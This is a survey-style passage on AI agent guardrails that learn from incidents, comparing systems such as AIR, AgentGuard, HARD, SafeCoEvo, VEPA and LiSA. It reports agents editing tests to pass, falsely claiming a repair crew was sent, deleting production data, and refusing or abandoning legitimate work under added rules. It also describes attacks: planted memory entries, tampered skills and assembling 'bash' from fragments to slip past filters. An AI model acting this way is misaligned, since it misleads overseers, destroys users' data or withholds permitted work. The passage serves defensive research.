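Repairing the damage doesn't change the agent, so it may make the same mistake on its next task. AIR therefore ends each incident response by writing a guardrail rule, which the harness checks before the agent acts. Other systems write rules from collections of failures. Some of these rules block an action, while others only advise the agent against it.

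### From one incident to a rule

After a repair, AIR collects the agent's plan, the tool call, the resulting state of the environment and the check that detected the incident. The agent uses these to describe the risky pattern in ordinary English, then writes a guardrail rule based on that description. Like an incident rule, a guardrail rule has a trigger and a check, but it checks the agent's plan, and its only response is to block the tool call.

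In the `/etc/passwd` example, the agent copied a list of user accounts into a project folder while preparing a report. Xiao and colleagues show a rule for this incident that applies when the agent is about to use Python and matches if the "plan suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders". If a user later asks for a similar report and the agent makes a similar plan, the harness blocks the tool call.

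The guardrail covers slightly different cases from the incident rule because it is based on where files come from, not whether they are sensitive. A private key in the user's home directory is not in a system directory, so the agent could plan to copy it into the project without triggering the guardrail. The guardrail would also stop the agent from copying `/etc/hosts`, a list of computer names and addresses that is harmless on most machines. Xiao and colleagues point out that the agent can still copy ordinary project files, but that doesn't help with either of these cases. The incident rule stays in force, so it could still detect the copied key afterwards.

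Such mismatches are hard to avoid when the agent learns from a single incident. The file listed user accounts, it came from `/etc`, and it ended up in an unprotected folder. Any of these facts could be the one that matters, so the agent has to guess which to put in the rule.

Writing the rule took 49 seconds on average for the code agent, 94 for the household agent and 36 for the computer-use agent. For the first two, this was about three times as long as detecting and repairing the incident combined. The agent has already repaired the harm by then, so the delay matters mainly if other agents rely on the same rules.

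### What the new rule adds

The guardrail covers harm that a developer had already described in an incident rule. Its main advantage over the rule is that it can prevent the action, which leaves no damage to repair.

A guardrail makes little difference when the harm is easily undone, as with a stray copy that nobody has read, but a lot when the harm is irreversible. In AIR's tests of the code agent, Xiao and colleagues marked repair as inapplicable in 18 of the 25 risk categories, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. In these categories, an incident rule without a guardrail would only alert the operator to each new loss.

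An incident also shows how the agent caused the harm. A developer who wrote a rule about exposed files might not have expected an agent to copy an account list when asked for a configuration report. The new guardrail can use the agent's actual plan, which was not available when the developer wrote the incident rule.

However, AIR writes a guardrail only after an incident rule has detected something, so a harm that no rule describes still goes unnoticed.

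The guardrail can also miss a known harm if the plan is vague. For example, if the agent wrote only that it would "gather the system configuration" and the copying appeared only in its code, a check on the plan might find nothing wrong.

### Rerunning the same tasks

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the guardrails reduce incidents over time by running a random sample of risky tasks in three rounds. In the first round, the agents had no guardrails. In the second, they had the rules from the first, and AIR added or refined a rule whenever an incident still occurred. In the third, they used the updated rules.

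| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final number of guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer-use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The drops for the code and household agents are far too large to be due to chance. The computer-use result is less certain because it started with only eight incidents and had no comparison run of the three rounds without guardrails.

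Xiao and colleagues conclude that the guardrails generalise beyond individual tasks. This has some support, since nine rules were enough to prevent 54 incidents, so each must have covered several tasks. But the tasks within a category are often very similar, and every round used the same ones. The experiment shows that AIR can stop incidents from recurring, but to show that the rules transfer, the researchers would have needed to test them on tasks that weren't used to write them.

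The incident counts also don't show how often the guardrails block safe plans. A harness that blocked every plan would have no incidents either. Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on safe tasks and found no false alarms, but they counted tasks wrongly flagged as incidents, not safe plans that a learned guardrail blocked.

### Testing on new tasks

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) used separate tasks for writing and testing its rules. It started with 642 documented failures by coding agents, used 461 of them (from 282 tasks) to write the rules, and tested the rules on 100 other tasks.

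Their method begins by turning each failure into a short record of what the agent was doing, what it did wrong, what happened as a result and where the evidence is. In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program without changing the tests. The agent edits a failing test so that it passes, and the bug remains. The method turns this into a rule with five parts:

- **When:** the task requires a fix to the program and a test exposes the bug.
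- **Do not:** change the test to get around the failure.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly calls for a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** fix the program and run the test again.
- **Apply at:** the stages where the agent changes the project and checks the result.

AIR's guardrails have no equivalent of "unless" or "instead". When one matches, the agent only learns that it can't go ahead.

The next step is to combine overlapping rules. A general rule can replace a specific one only if it covers the same cases without restricting any additional legitimate work. This reduced the 461 records to 15 rules, in five groups. Before the agent uses a tool, a short guide directs it to the relevant group, so it doesn't have to read all 15 for every request. The rules are only text in the model's context, so the agent can still take an action that they prohibit.

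Each test task had several steps, one of which was a trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent was supposed to deal with the trap and finish whatever legitimate work was still possible. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without them.

| Outcome | Without the rules (300 runs) | With the rules (300 runs) |
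|---|---|---|
| Did something abnormal, such as exceeding the task or making an unsupported claim | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Finished all the legitimate work that was still possible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

This is better evidence of transfer than AIR's three rounds, although the improvement is smaller. In 33 of the 100 tasks, the agent behaved abnormally both with and without the rules. The tasks were also partly familiar, because they came from the same collection as the failures behind the rules and every test run used the same codebase, a Python library called Click. An agent working on different software, such as a payroll system, might benefit less.

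The fall in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3. But the increase in unnecessary refusals is clear. Reviewers credited the rules with preventing an abnormal action in 129 runs, and in 29 of these the agent also left legitimate work undone. An agent that correctly refuses one unsafe step may abandon the harmless steps after it, even when its instructions include an alternative.

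Three people reviewed every run and mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.87). However, they could tell which runs used the rules because the instructions appeared in the trajectory, which may have influenced their judgements. The rules increased spending per run by only 2.5% and time per run by only 3.9%.

### Choosing between an instruction and a filter

An instruction like Dai and Wang's depends on the agent's cooperation, but the harness can enforce a tool filter without it by comparing each tool call with a fixed pattern and refusing any that match. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, a system that can write either kind of guardrail.

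When an attack succeeds, a language model called the router reads the trajectory and decides which kind of rule would have helped:

1. If the failure was a misjudgement, for instance about who had authority to give an order, the router sends it to a policy writer. This model revises a short list of security principles in the agent's prompt. Its instructions tell it to broaden an existing principle where possible instead of adding another.
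2. If one recognisable tool call did the damage, the router sends the failure to a filter writer. This model has to find the harmful call and the part of it that made it harmful, such as a path to a system file. It then writes a pattern that matches similar calls.
3. If the router's confidence in choosing a filter is below 0.55, the failure goes to the policy writer, because a bad filter would block harmless work.

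HARD processes failures in batches of eight, which encourages the writers to look for what several attacks have in common. Ruan and colleagues used half the attacks in each category to develop the rules and the other half to test them. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. The table gives the percentage of test attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No added defence | Filters only | Policies only | Both |
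|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes a malicious request | 66.3 | 53.0 | 16.9 | 12.1 |
| Someone plants instructions in material the agent reads | 20.5 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Someone plants false entries in the agent's memory | 63.9 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 13.9 |
| Someone tampers with an add-on "skill" that the agent uses | 60.5 | 45.7 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| The user spreads a malicious request over several turns | 30.9 | 26.5 | 4.8 | 12.1 |

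The paper's text gives different figures for the combined version against the first four attacks (15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%). Both sets show a large improvement.

Policies alone did better than filters alone in every row except the one on memory. Two of the paper's examples help explain when each works. In both, the researchers gave the policy writer and the filter writer the same failure, then repeated the attack.

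In one case, a user said they were doing a security audit and asked for a list of programs that run with their owner's privileges. An attacker can use such programs to gain control of a machine. The new filter blocked the search command because it has a distinctive form. Under the new policy, which made an exception for authorised defenders, the agent accepted the word "audit" as authorisation and ran the search.

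In the other case, the user wanted a software package that would steal cloud credentials during installation. The agent with the new policy recognised the purpose and refused. The new filter looked for lines containing both a credential name and a term for gaining extra privileges. The malicious code had them on different lines, so the filter missed it.

Attackers can also rewrite a command to avoid a filter. In one multi-turn attack, the user had the agent store "ba" in one variable and "sh" in another, then join them and run the result. This starts the command-line program `bash` without its name appearing in the command. None of the combined version's 18 filters matched, its policies didn't stop the agent, and the command ran. With policies alone, the agent refused.

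Adding filters made the defence against these attacks worse. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the filters had weakened the policies. The router had sent many failures to the filter writer, so the policy writer had fewer examples from which to learn a general principle. They didn't test this explanation separately.

Adding more filters did little to stop new attacks. After five rounds, the filters-only version had accumulated 97 filters. Attacks it had learned from succeeded 23.2% of the time, down from 36.6%, but new attacks still succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 30.9% without any added defence.

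The agent generally stayed useful. The combined version completed 91% to 97% of harmless tasks, about as many as the undefended agent. When someone had tampered with its memory, it completed 85.9% of the user's legitimate requests, compared with 57.8% without the defence.

But that result depended on which model wrote the rules. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, task completion under the memory attack fell to 7.2%, though the agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary harmless tasks. An operator who tested the new rules only on harmless tasks would have missed the problem.

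### Learning while the agent is in use

HARD can reuse the same training attacks in each round, but a deployed agent gets its tasks in sequence and can apply what it learns from one only to later ones. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed for this situation.

SafeCoEvo updates its protections at two speeds. After each task, a language model reads the trajectory and a verdict on the result, and may revise any of five sets of instructions:

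- general safety principles
- lessons from earlier tasks
- procedures for recurring situations
- guidance on what the agent has authority to do
- guidance on how to interpret warnings from the guard, a separate small model that judges whether individual steps are safe

Less often, the researchers retrain the guard itself on the steps it has judged, penalising it more for calling an unsafe step safe than for calling a safe step unsafe.

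One example shows how the system writes a lesson. A user reports power cuts in the north of a city and asks the agent to deal with them. The agent finds three electricity grids, called Sectors 1, 2 and 3, and notes that it isn't clear which one is in the north. It picks Sector 1 anyway, sends a maintenance team and tries to restore the power. A final check shows no team on its way, but the agent tells the user it has sent one.

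SafeCoEvo derives two lessons from this. If the agent notices that a target is ambiguous, it should resolve the ambiguity before changing critical infrastructure. If a check contradicts what the agent is about to report, the agent should report what the check found. The system leaves out details such as electricity and the northern sector so that the lessons can apply elsewhere.

The model that writes the updates can record a lesson after one task, but its instructions allow a new procedure only when the same problem has appeared in at least three tasks. They also prohibit lessons that teach the agent to get around a safety check, even if the check was wrong. This is sensible because an agent that learned only from whether it completed its tasks might learn to get around whatever had stopped it.

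Cheng and colleagues ran SafeCoEvo on a sequence of 1,024 tasks, retraining the guard after the first 512. They then froze the system and tested it on 300 more tasks. SHE is an earlier system that also revises an agent's protections based on its trajectories. The figures are percentages of tasks with an unsafe outcome.

| System | During the 1,024 tasks | On the 300 further tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without protection | 74.7 | 74.7 |
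| SHE | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| SafeCoEvo without any updates | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| SafeCoEvo with updated instructions only | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| SafeCoEvo with updated instructions and a retrained guard | 14.0 | 7.7 |

The agent also completed more of the 1,024 tasks, with a success rate of 76.1% under the full system and 63.9% under SHE. Most of the improvement came from the instructions. On the 300 further tasks, retraining the guard didn't reduce unsafe outcomes and raised task success by only about one percentage point.

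The overall figures combine two kinds of task with very different results. The updated system had no unsafe outcomes on the 200 tasks, out of 300, that involved a deliberate attack. The other 100 tested safety more generally, like the task about power cuts. On these, the updated system had unsafe outcomes in 23% of tasks, compared with 17% for the version that had learned nothing. Training the guard further on the full sequence brought the figure back down to 17%.

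A difference of six tasks in 100 may not mean much, but there is no sign that experience helped with these tasks. About 60% of the tasks SafeCoEvo learned from were attacks, so its lessons may suit attacks better than requests that are merely vague.

SafeCoEvo also received the benchmark's verdict after every task, which is more reliable than any signal available to a company using an agent. HARD relied on another model to identify successful attacks, and AgentGuard relied on failures that people had already reviewed. The quality of AIR's rules depends on how well the agent judges that an incident has occurred. None of these systems can learn from an incident that the detector misses, and they may learn to avoid something harmless if the detector raises a false alarm.

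### Comparing the forms a rule can take

These systems put what they learn into three main forms, which suit different harms.

| | Plain-language plan check | Loaded instruction | Executable tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by | AIR | AgentGuard, HARD's policies, SafeCoEvo | HARD's filters |
| Reach | Any danger that is recognisable from the plan | Anything the agent does, including what it tells the user | Only tool calls that match the pattern |
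| Predictability | A model may judge the same plan differently on another run, but a match always blocks | The agent may overlook the instruction or decide that it doesn't apply | The same call always gets the same answer |
| Ease of audit | Easy to read, and the harness can log each block, but nobody knows exactly what it covers | Easy to read, but hard to tell whether it affected a run | Easy to test on old tool calls, but a long list of patterns is hard to read |

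A filter's main advantage in an audit is that an operator can run it over last month's tool calls and see exactly which ones it would have refused. An operator can also test a plan check on old plans, but its answers may change with the model. An instruction is harder still to test because it affects what the agent decides to do, so the operator has to run the agent again to see its effect.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that filters worked better than instructions, unlike in HARD, but it tested a different kind of error. Its three handwritten checks examine each proposed tool call for invalid arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. When a call fails a check, the agent receives an explanation and can try again. On all six models tested, these checks improved accuracy more than a safety instruction in the prompt did, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. They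 corrected 19.9% of the failures and wrongly interfered with only 0.5% of correct behaviour.

The two results are compatible. A missing customer number is visible in the tool call, so software can detect it reliably and tell the agent what to fix. Whether a software package is meant to steal credentials depends on the purpose of its code, which is hard to capture in a pattern. Also, people wrote Naik and colleagues' checks after studying the common failures, while HARD's models wrote their own. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, whose agent platform is part of the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

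An operator can combine the forms. For the copied account list, a filter could block Python code that contains both a copy command and a path beginning with `/etc/`. AIR's plan check might catch a version of the code that the filter missed, as long as the plan included the copying. With an instruction in AgentGuard's format, the operator could tell the agent to read the settings it needs and write them into the report without copying any files, and only this instruction would help the user get the report they asked for.

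The PocketOS deletion is a stronger case for a filter. By the agent's own account, it thought it was deleting a staging volume, so an instruction never to delete production data might have made no difference. A plan check that mentioned production could also have failed, because the plan would have described the volume as staging. A filter that held every request to delete a volume until a person approved it would not have depended on what the agent believed. But it would have needed to recognise the request, and it would also have interrupted deletions that really were in staging.

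## Keeping the guardrail set correct over time

Each incident can add a guardrail, and the new rule then applies to later tasks alongside all the older ones. A growing set of rules can go wrong in four ways:

- A rule can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose an agent emails a salary spreadsheet to a client. A rule against emailing `salaries.xlsx` would miss a renamed copy, while a rule against emailing any spreadsheet would stop ordinary work.
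- Rules can contradict each other. One forbids sending confidential files outside the company, and another lets the auditors have whatever they ask for. The auditors work for an outside firm.
- A rule can outlive its reason. A team bans a deployment script that once wiped a test server. Somebody fixes the script a month later, but the ban stays.
- A rule can come from a false or planted report. A user who wants a blocked file reports the refusal as a mistake, and the guardrail learns to release similar files.

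### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

Guardrails that learn only from attacks tend to block ordinary requests that look like attacks. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful agent tasks with similar harmless ones. Two earlier guardrails that learn by storing past cases refused 28% to 53% of the harmless tasks.

MEMBRANE stores each attack with a harmless counterpart. For example, an entry about people who use fiction or research as a cover for weapons questions also includes an instruction for the guardrail to allow brainstorming about defensive safety protocols. MEMBRANE refused 7% to 14% of the harmless tasks. Removing these paired criteria raised average refusals of harmless tasks from 6.3% to 20.5%. MEMBRANE still let through 53.2% of the harmful tasks that used persuasion.

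Learning from live traffic made MEMBRANE refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. In one test, it learned from persuasion attacks, a type it had not seen before, as they arrived. By the end, it let through 34.5% of the harmful tasks, compared with 73.9% for a version that had stopped learning. But it also refused 17.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 5.1% for the other version. Refusals of harmless requests rose in 11 of 12 such tests, and an operator who tracked only blocked attacks would miss this increase.

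*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, the system that the security company Sangfor uses to update its production guardrail. After a person confirms a new threat, SESG generates training examples, including harmless ones that resemble the threat. When the guardrail had to learn to refuse help with gambling, all the new harmless examples were also about gambling, such as requests for material that discourages it. With unrelated harmless examples, the model could have learned to refuse anything that mentioned gambling.

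### A formal test for contradictions

A conflict between two rules written in ordinary English may appear only when a model interprets them in a particular case, so software can't easily check for conflicts in advance. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses formal rules instead. A language model first turns each agent action into a record with eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. The entries come from fixed lists, so the sensitivity of the data, for example, might be "public" or "confidential".

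A rule consists of conditions on the record and a decision, which is either to allow or to refuse. It applies only when the record meets every condition. The rule's scope is the set of all possible records that do so. Two rules r and r′, with decisions d(r) and d(r′), conflict if

d(r) ≠ d(r′) and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅

In words, the rules give opposite decisions and at least one possible record falls under both. No such record has to have occurred yet.

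The auditors' case shows how this works:

| Rule | Conditions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | The data is confidential and the recipient is external | Refuse |
| B | The recipient is an auditor | Allow |

A record with confidential data and an external auditor meets the conditions of both rules, so the two rules conflict. VEPA's software would reject the pair and return it to the language model that proposed the change. The model could add "the recipient is not an auditor" to rule A, or limit rule B to public data. Either change removes the overlap, but they have opposite effects on the auditors. The conflict check can't determine which is right, so the choice depends on the labelled examples VEPA has received.

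VEPA treats missing information as an ordinary value, "unknown", so an unknown recipient counts as "not an auditor". Rule A still refuses in that case, which is the cautious outcome. But a rule that allowed messages to anyone "not external" would also allow them to unknown recipients, unless its author explicitly excluded "unknown".

The definition also leaves out some practical contradictions. For example, one rule might block edits to any system file that has no backup copy, while another blocks copying system files. Because both rules block actions, they don't conflict under VEPA's definition, yet together they make the edit impossible.

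### How VEPA accepts an update

After each batch of decisions, VEPA receives the correct answers for some of them. A language model then proposes up to 30 revisions, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. Software discards any revision with an invalid rule or a conflict, then scores the rest separately on cases the old rules got wrong and cases they got right. Each score is an F1 score averaged over "allow" and "refuse" decisions.

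VEPA scores each revision on the old failures and on the old successes, then chooses the revision whose lower score is highest. A revision that scores 0.90 on the failures and 0.70 on the successes would lose to one that scores 0.80 and 0.85. VEPA can therefore accept an update that reverses some correct decisions, although it strictly requires updates to be free of conflict. In tests, updates made 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for the other learning systems.

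A new rule also needs evidence before it can block or allow anything. VEPA counts the labelled cases within the rule's scope that agree or disagree with the rule's decision. The median estimate of the rule's error rate must be below 5%, which takes at least 13 supporting cases if there are no disagreements, about 32 if there is one, and about 51 if there are two. This standard is fairly lenient, since by the system's own estimate there could be an almost 50% chance that the true rate is above 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the cases used to write a rule can count in its favour, which makes it look more reliable than it may be on new cases.

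The researchers tested VEPA on recorded agent activity from three safety and security benchmarks, normally revealing the correct answers for half the cases after each round. On a mixture of all three, VEPA's final F1 was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA, which learns plain-language policies. When the researchers reversed 10% of the revealed answers, VEPA scored 0.81 and LiSA scored 0.76.

These scores cover only the cases that VEPA's active rules could decide. In the separate benchmark tests, such rules eventually covered about 80% to 89% of new cases, but VEPA still did best when the researchers passed the remaining cases to a language model. Removing the checks for validity and conflicts lowered F1 by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03. Four of the researchers also worked on LiSA, so a comparison by an outside group would be useful for both systems.

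### The model that fills in the records

VEPA's formal checks begin only after a language model has filled in the record. If the model lists an outside contractor as an employee, the rule against sending confidential data to outsiders won't apply. An attacker could also write text that misleads the model. The model is told to enter "unknown" when evidence is missing and never to assume authorisation, but it can still make mistakes.

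Nguyen and colleagues suggest having trusted software fill in more of the record directly. At PocketOS, where the agent mistook a production volume for a staging one, such software could have looked up the volume at the hosting provider.

The fixed lists also limit what VEPA can learn. If the record has no entry for staging or production, no rule can distinguish them until somebody extends the format.

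### Caution with a few user reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the guardrail model unchanged and adds policies based on the mistakes that users report. At the end of each day, a stronger language model turns the new reports into broad policies. These are written in plain language, so LiSA doesn't need a fixed record format. One policy from the tests allows people in confidential roles to share general or public information as long as they disclose no protected data.

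A broad policy reaches the guardrail model only when enough evidence supports it. If s reports support the policy and c contradict it, then

confidence = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The beta distribution describes how likely different values of the policy's true accuracy are, given the reports so far. The policy's confidence is the 5th percentile of this distribution, a pessimistic estimate because the true accuracy has a 95% chance of being higher under the model. When no reports contradict the policy, its confidence is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), where s is the number of supporting reports. One supporting report gives a confidence of 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61. LiSA's threshold is 0.55, so a policy needs five supporting reports if none contradict it, or about seven if one does. The policy on public information had 170 supporting reports and 2 contradictions, for a confidence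 of 0.964.

LiSA also adds narrow local rules where similar cases have opposite answers. In one group of cases, somebody tells another person that Ben attended a lecture. Sharing this was generally acceptable for public lectures and interfaith events, but not when Ben had been meeting a fringe group with radical beliefs. LiSA gives the guardrail model a rule for each side and the details that distinguish the two. If no policy or local rule is available for a case, the original guardrail decides alone.

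Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on two privacy benchmarks and AgentHarm. The table gives the average F1 on separate test cases after the last day, for different shares of false labels in the reports.

| Guardrail | No false labels | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looks up similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Uses broad policies without LiSA's safeguards | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
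| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The confidence threshold mattered most when reports were unreliable. Without it, LiSA's F1 fell from 0.959 with no false labels to 0.854 when 20% were false. The local rules contributed more when reports were accurate, and removing them lowered F1 from 0.962 to 0.931.

The threshold doesn't apply to local rules, and one false report next to a similar correct one can be enough to create them. A new broad policy also starts with credit for every report that day with the same correct answer, even if the report concerned a different subject. Six reports of wrongly blocked requests could therefore put a permissive policy into use immediately, even if only one was relevant. VEPA is safer because it counts only the cases a rule covers.

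The simulated users were also unusually helpful, since they reported every mistake the guardrail made. Their false labels were independent, whereas real users may share a misconception or want the same restriction lifted.

### Planted reports

An attacker would choose the false reports that have the greatest effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of this by corrupting 10% of the revealed answers, all of them about prompt injection. VEPA's final F1 was 0.83, only slightly above the next best system's 0.81.

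Choi and colleagues planted false entries in MEMBRANE's memory to make it refuse harmless requests. Refusals rose from 10.8% to at most 15.4% when the entries had to pass through the normal learning process, and reached 32.1% when the attacker could write to the memory directly. Attempts to make MEMBRANE accept harmful requests raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to at most 2.5%. An attacker could therefore do more damage by making the system useless for a particular subject than by getting a harmful request through.

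The researchers fixed this by giving entries from unverified sources a tenth of the normal weight when MEMBRANE searched its memory. The planted entries stopped appearing in the results, and refusals returned to 10.8% or less. The researchers didn't test an attacker who also knew the guardrail's prompt, who might do better. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats the safety of the evidence behind guardrail updates as unresolved, even when an update improves detection.

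### 118 failures in one repository

Outside benchmarks, a rule set also has to change as the work it governs changes. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studied this for six weeks in a personal repository of job applications, language notes and administrative records. Three AI agent tools edited the repository daily under shared rules. Each repeatable mistake was supposed to lead to a written rule or an automated check.

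The study recorded 118 failures. Of these, 39 recurred after a fix, 8 did not recur for at least seven days, and the outcome of the other 71 was unknown, usually because less than a week had passed. The true recurrence rate could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 93%. The rate is also a poor measure of how well rules work, because 57 of the fixes only corrected the affected document or record and added no rule or check.

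Outdated documentation accounted for 48 failures. For example, one file gave the wrong number of task guides after somebody added a guide. Each automated check stopped one kind of outdated statement, but another kind appeared within one to nine days.

The rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A size limit shortened the main rule file, but rules moved into other files. A manual clean-up then reduced the total to 11,877 words, but it had risen to 15,122 by day 41.

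Some guardrails caused failures or missed commands they should have caught. A filter for dangerous commands blocked a harmless documentation edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm happened again weeks later. The filter recognised `git reset --hard`, which can discard unsaved work, but missed the same command with an extra option after `git`. A background job meant to keep agents from editing outdated files synchronised the repository while they were working. It temporarily set aside unsaved edits 197 times, sometimes causing file conflicts.

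### Rules that may no longer be needed

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five past failures in copies of the repository, with and without their fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each version three times and completed four of the five tasks. In one of those four, the outdated count reappeared in all three runs without its fix, an automated check, and in neither of the two completed runs with it. The other three failures didn't occur in either version.

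In the fifth task, the agent declined in all six runs because of another guardrail, which required it to put off non-essential work when a deadline was close. The computer's clock was later than the date of the saved repository, so old deadlines looked urgent.

A newer model may no longer need some of the rules, but three runs without a failure are weak evidence of that, and the original failures happened with different models. In the test of the filter for destructive commands, the agent never tried one, so the filter had nothing to block. Keeping an unused filter does little harm, and removing protection against data loss on this evidence would be reckless. A written instruction is a better candidate for removal because it takes up space in the model's context whether or not it helps.

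This record covers one repository and comes from one person, who also designed the system, wrote most of the fixes, chose the failures to replay and settled disagreements about how to classify them. Mistakes corrected in conversation often went unrecorded, while audits on a single day produced 35 of the 48 documentation failures. The counts therefore can't be taken as typical of coding agents, but the cases where guardrails interfered with work are useful warnings.

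### Testing a rule before it takes effect

In the procedure Xiao and colleagues describe, AIR adds a new guardrail to its active set as soon as the agent has written it. A short acceptance test before that step could catch many bad rules. The table applies such a test to a rule against emailing salary data outside the company.

| Step | Example | Systems that perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the incident with and without the rule | Repeat the request that led the agent to email the spreadsheet | VEPA tests rules on recorded failures; Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reran the agent, but after the fixes were in use |
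| Try variants | Rename the file, paste the figures into a message or share a link | SESG generates variants for training |
| Run safe look-alike tasks | Email a client the project budget, or send salary data to the payroll team | MEMBRANE and SESG learn from harmless counterparts; VEPA rechecks earlier correct decisions |
| Check for conflicts | Compare the rule with one that gives auditors access to payroll records | VEPA; LiSA finds similar cases with opposite answers but keeps a rule for each |
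| Set a review date | Test again in three months or when the model changes, whichever comes first | None sets a date; VEPA and LiSA can suspend a rule when evidence against it accumulates |

The replays are quick and cheap enough to repeat at each review. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Each version should run several times. If the agent never repeats the mistake, even without the rule, the operator can still check the rule against the recorded plan or tool call.

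Some rules are needed before this much testing can be done. Under VEPA's evidence requirement, a rule against deleting production databases might need 13 labelled examples before it took effect, which is far too many if each one is a real deletion. When a rule is meant to prevent irreversible harm, the operator can immediately require a person's approval for every matching action and run the acceptance test in the meantime. Each approval or refusal provides another labelled example.

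## Testing across code, household and computer-use agents

An acceptance test can show whether one new rule works, but to test a whole response system, researchers have to let agents cause harm somewhere safe and follow each incident from detection to repair. Xiao and colleagues published such a test of AIR at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2026. It covered code, household and computer-use agents.

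GPT-5 was the model used in every role, from planning the agents' actions to writing the guardrails. The researchers wrote the 80 incident rules themselves, with 25 for the code agent, 31 for the household agent and 24 for the computer-use agent.

### Where the tasks came from

AIR's code tasks come from *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 25 kinds of risky code. Twelve kinds came from earlier safety tests and 13 from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Guo and colleagues wrote one example of each by hand, then had GPT-4 and Mistral-Large produce variations, for instance with different variable names or libraries. They discarded the harmless or overlong ones, made sure the rest ran, and kept 30 of each kind, or 750 in all. Versions in Bash and in plain English brought the total to 4,050.

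A RedCode task explicitly asks the agent to run risky code or follow a description. Xiao and colleagues mention flaws that didn't appear in the code their agent wrote, so they probably used the descriptions. Either way, the request contains the dangerous step, which should make the resulting incident easier to recognise. The PocketOS agent had a routine job, and nothing in its task would have suggested that it would delete a database.

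The household tasks come from *SafeAgentBench* (2024), which has explicit and implicit hazards. Xiao and colleagues used 25 tasks in each of ten categories, from fires to damaged furniture. In the benchmark's original tests, even agents running the best models struggled to refuse hazardous tasks, and a better model improved an agent's planning much more than its awareness of danger.

For the computer-use agent, the researchers took seven *RiOSWorld* (2025) categories that work in a browser, with 30 tasks in each. The categories include phishing sites, fraudulent accounts and text that lures the agent into doing something unsafe.

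The safe tasks were 50 harmless chores from SafeAgentBench and 35 browser tasks from OSWorld, a general test of how well agents use a computer.

### What each count includes

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Incidents | Risky tasks in which the agent actually caused the harm |
| Detected | Incidents that AIR recognised |
| Repaired | Incidents that AIR contained, returning the environment to a safe state |
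| Eradicated | Incidents for which AIR wrote a guardrail that prevented the same incident in later runs |

The incident count excludes tasks that the agent refused or couldn't carry out, which makes sense in a test of incident response because those tasks left nothing to respond to. The percentages below are therefore shares of incidents, calculated from totals of the paper's results by category.

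| | Code | Household | Computer-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (95.6%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (93.6%) |
| Repaired | 122 of the 122 scored | 134 (93.7%) | 43 (91.5%) |
| Eradicated | 535 (94.4%) | 138 (96.5%) | 43 (91.5%) |

The paper's abstract reports all three success rates as above 90%, which matches these totals. Its introduction claims repair and eradication rates above 95% in every domain. The household repair rate falls short of that at 93.7%, whether measured against all incidents or only detected ones, because AIR detected every household incident. The computer-use rates and the code eradication rate exceed 95% only when measured against detected incidents.

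### Missed incidents and extra eradications

AIR missed 25 code incidents, all in five of the 25 categories. Nineteen of them involved either biased code or programs with no default case to handle input the programmer didn't expect. AIR detected all 419 incidents in the other 20 categories. A copied file or a stopped process leaves something in the environment that the agent can look for, but to find a flaw in a program's logic, the agent has to read the code it has just written and notice what is wrong.

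Xiao and colleagues attribute the low counts to the agent often not reproducing the risky behaviour, rather than to failures of detection, and give the missing default case as an example. But a task without the risky behaviour isn't an incident by the paper's own definition, so it shouldn't be among the 30 listed for that category. Either AIR missed 11 real incidents there or the incident count is too high.

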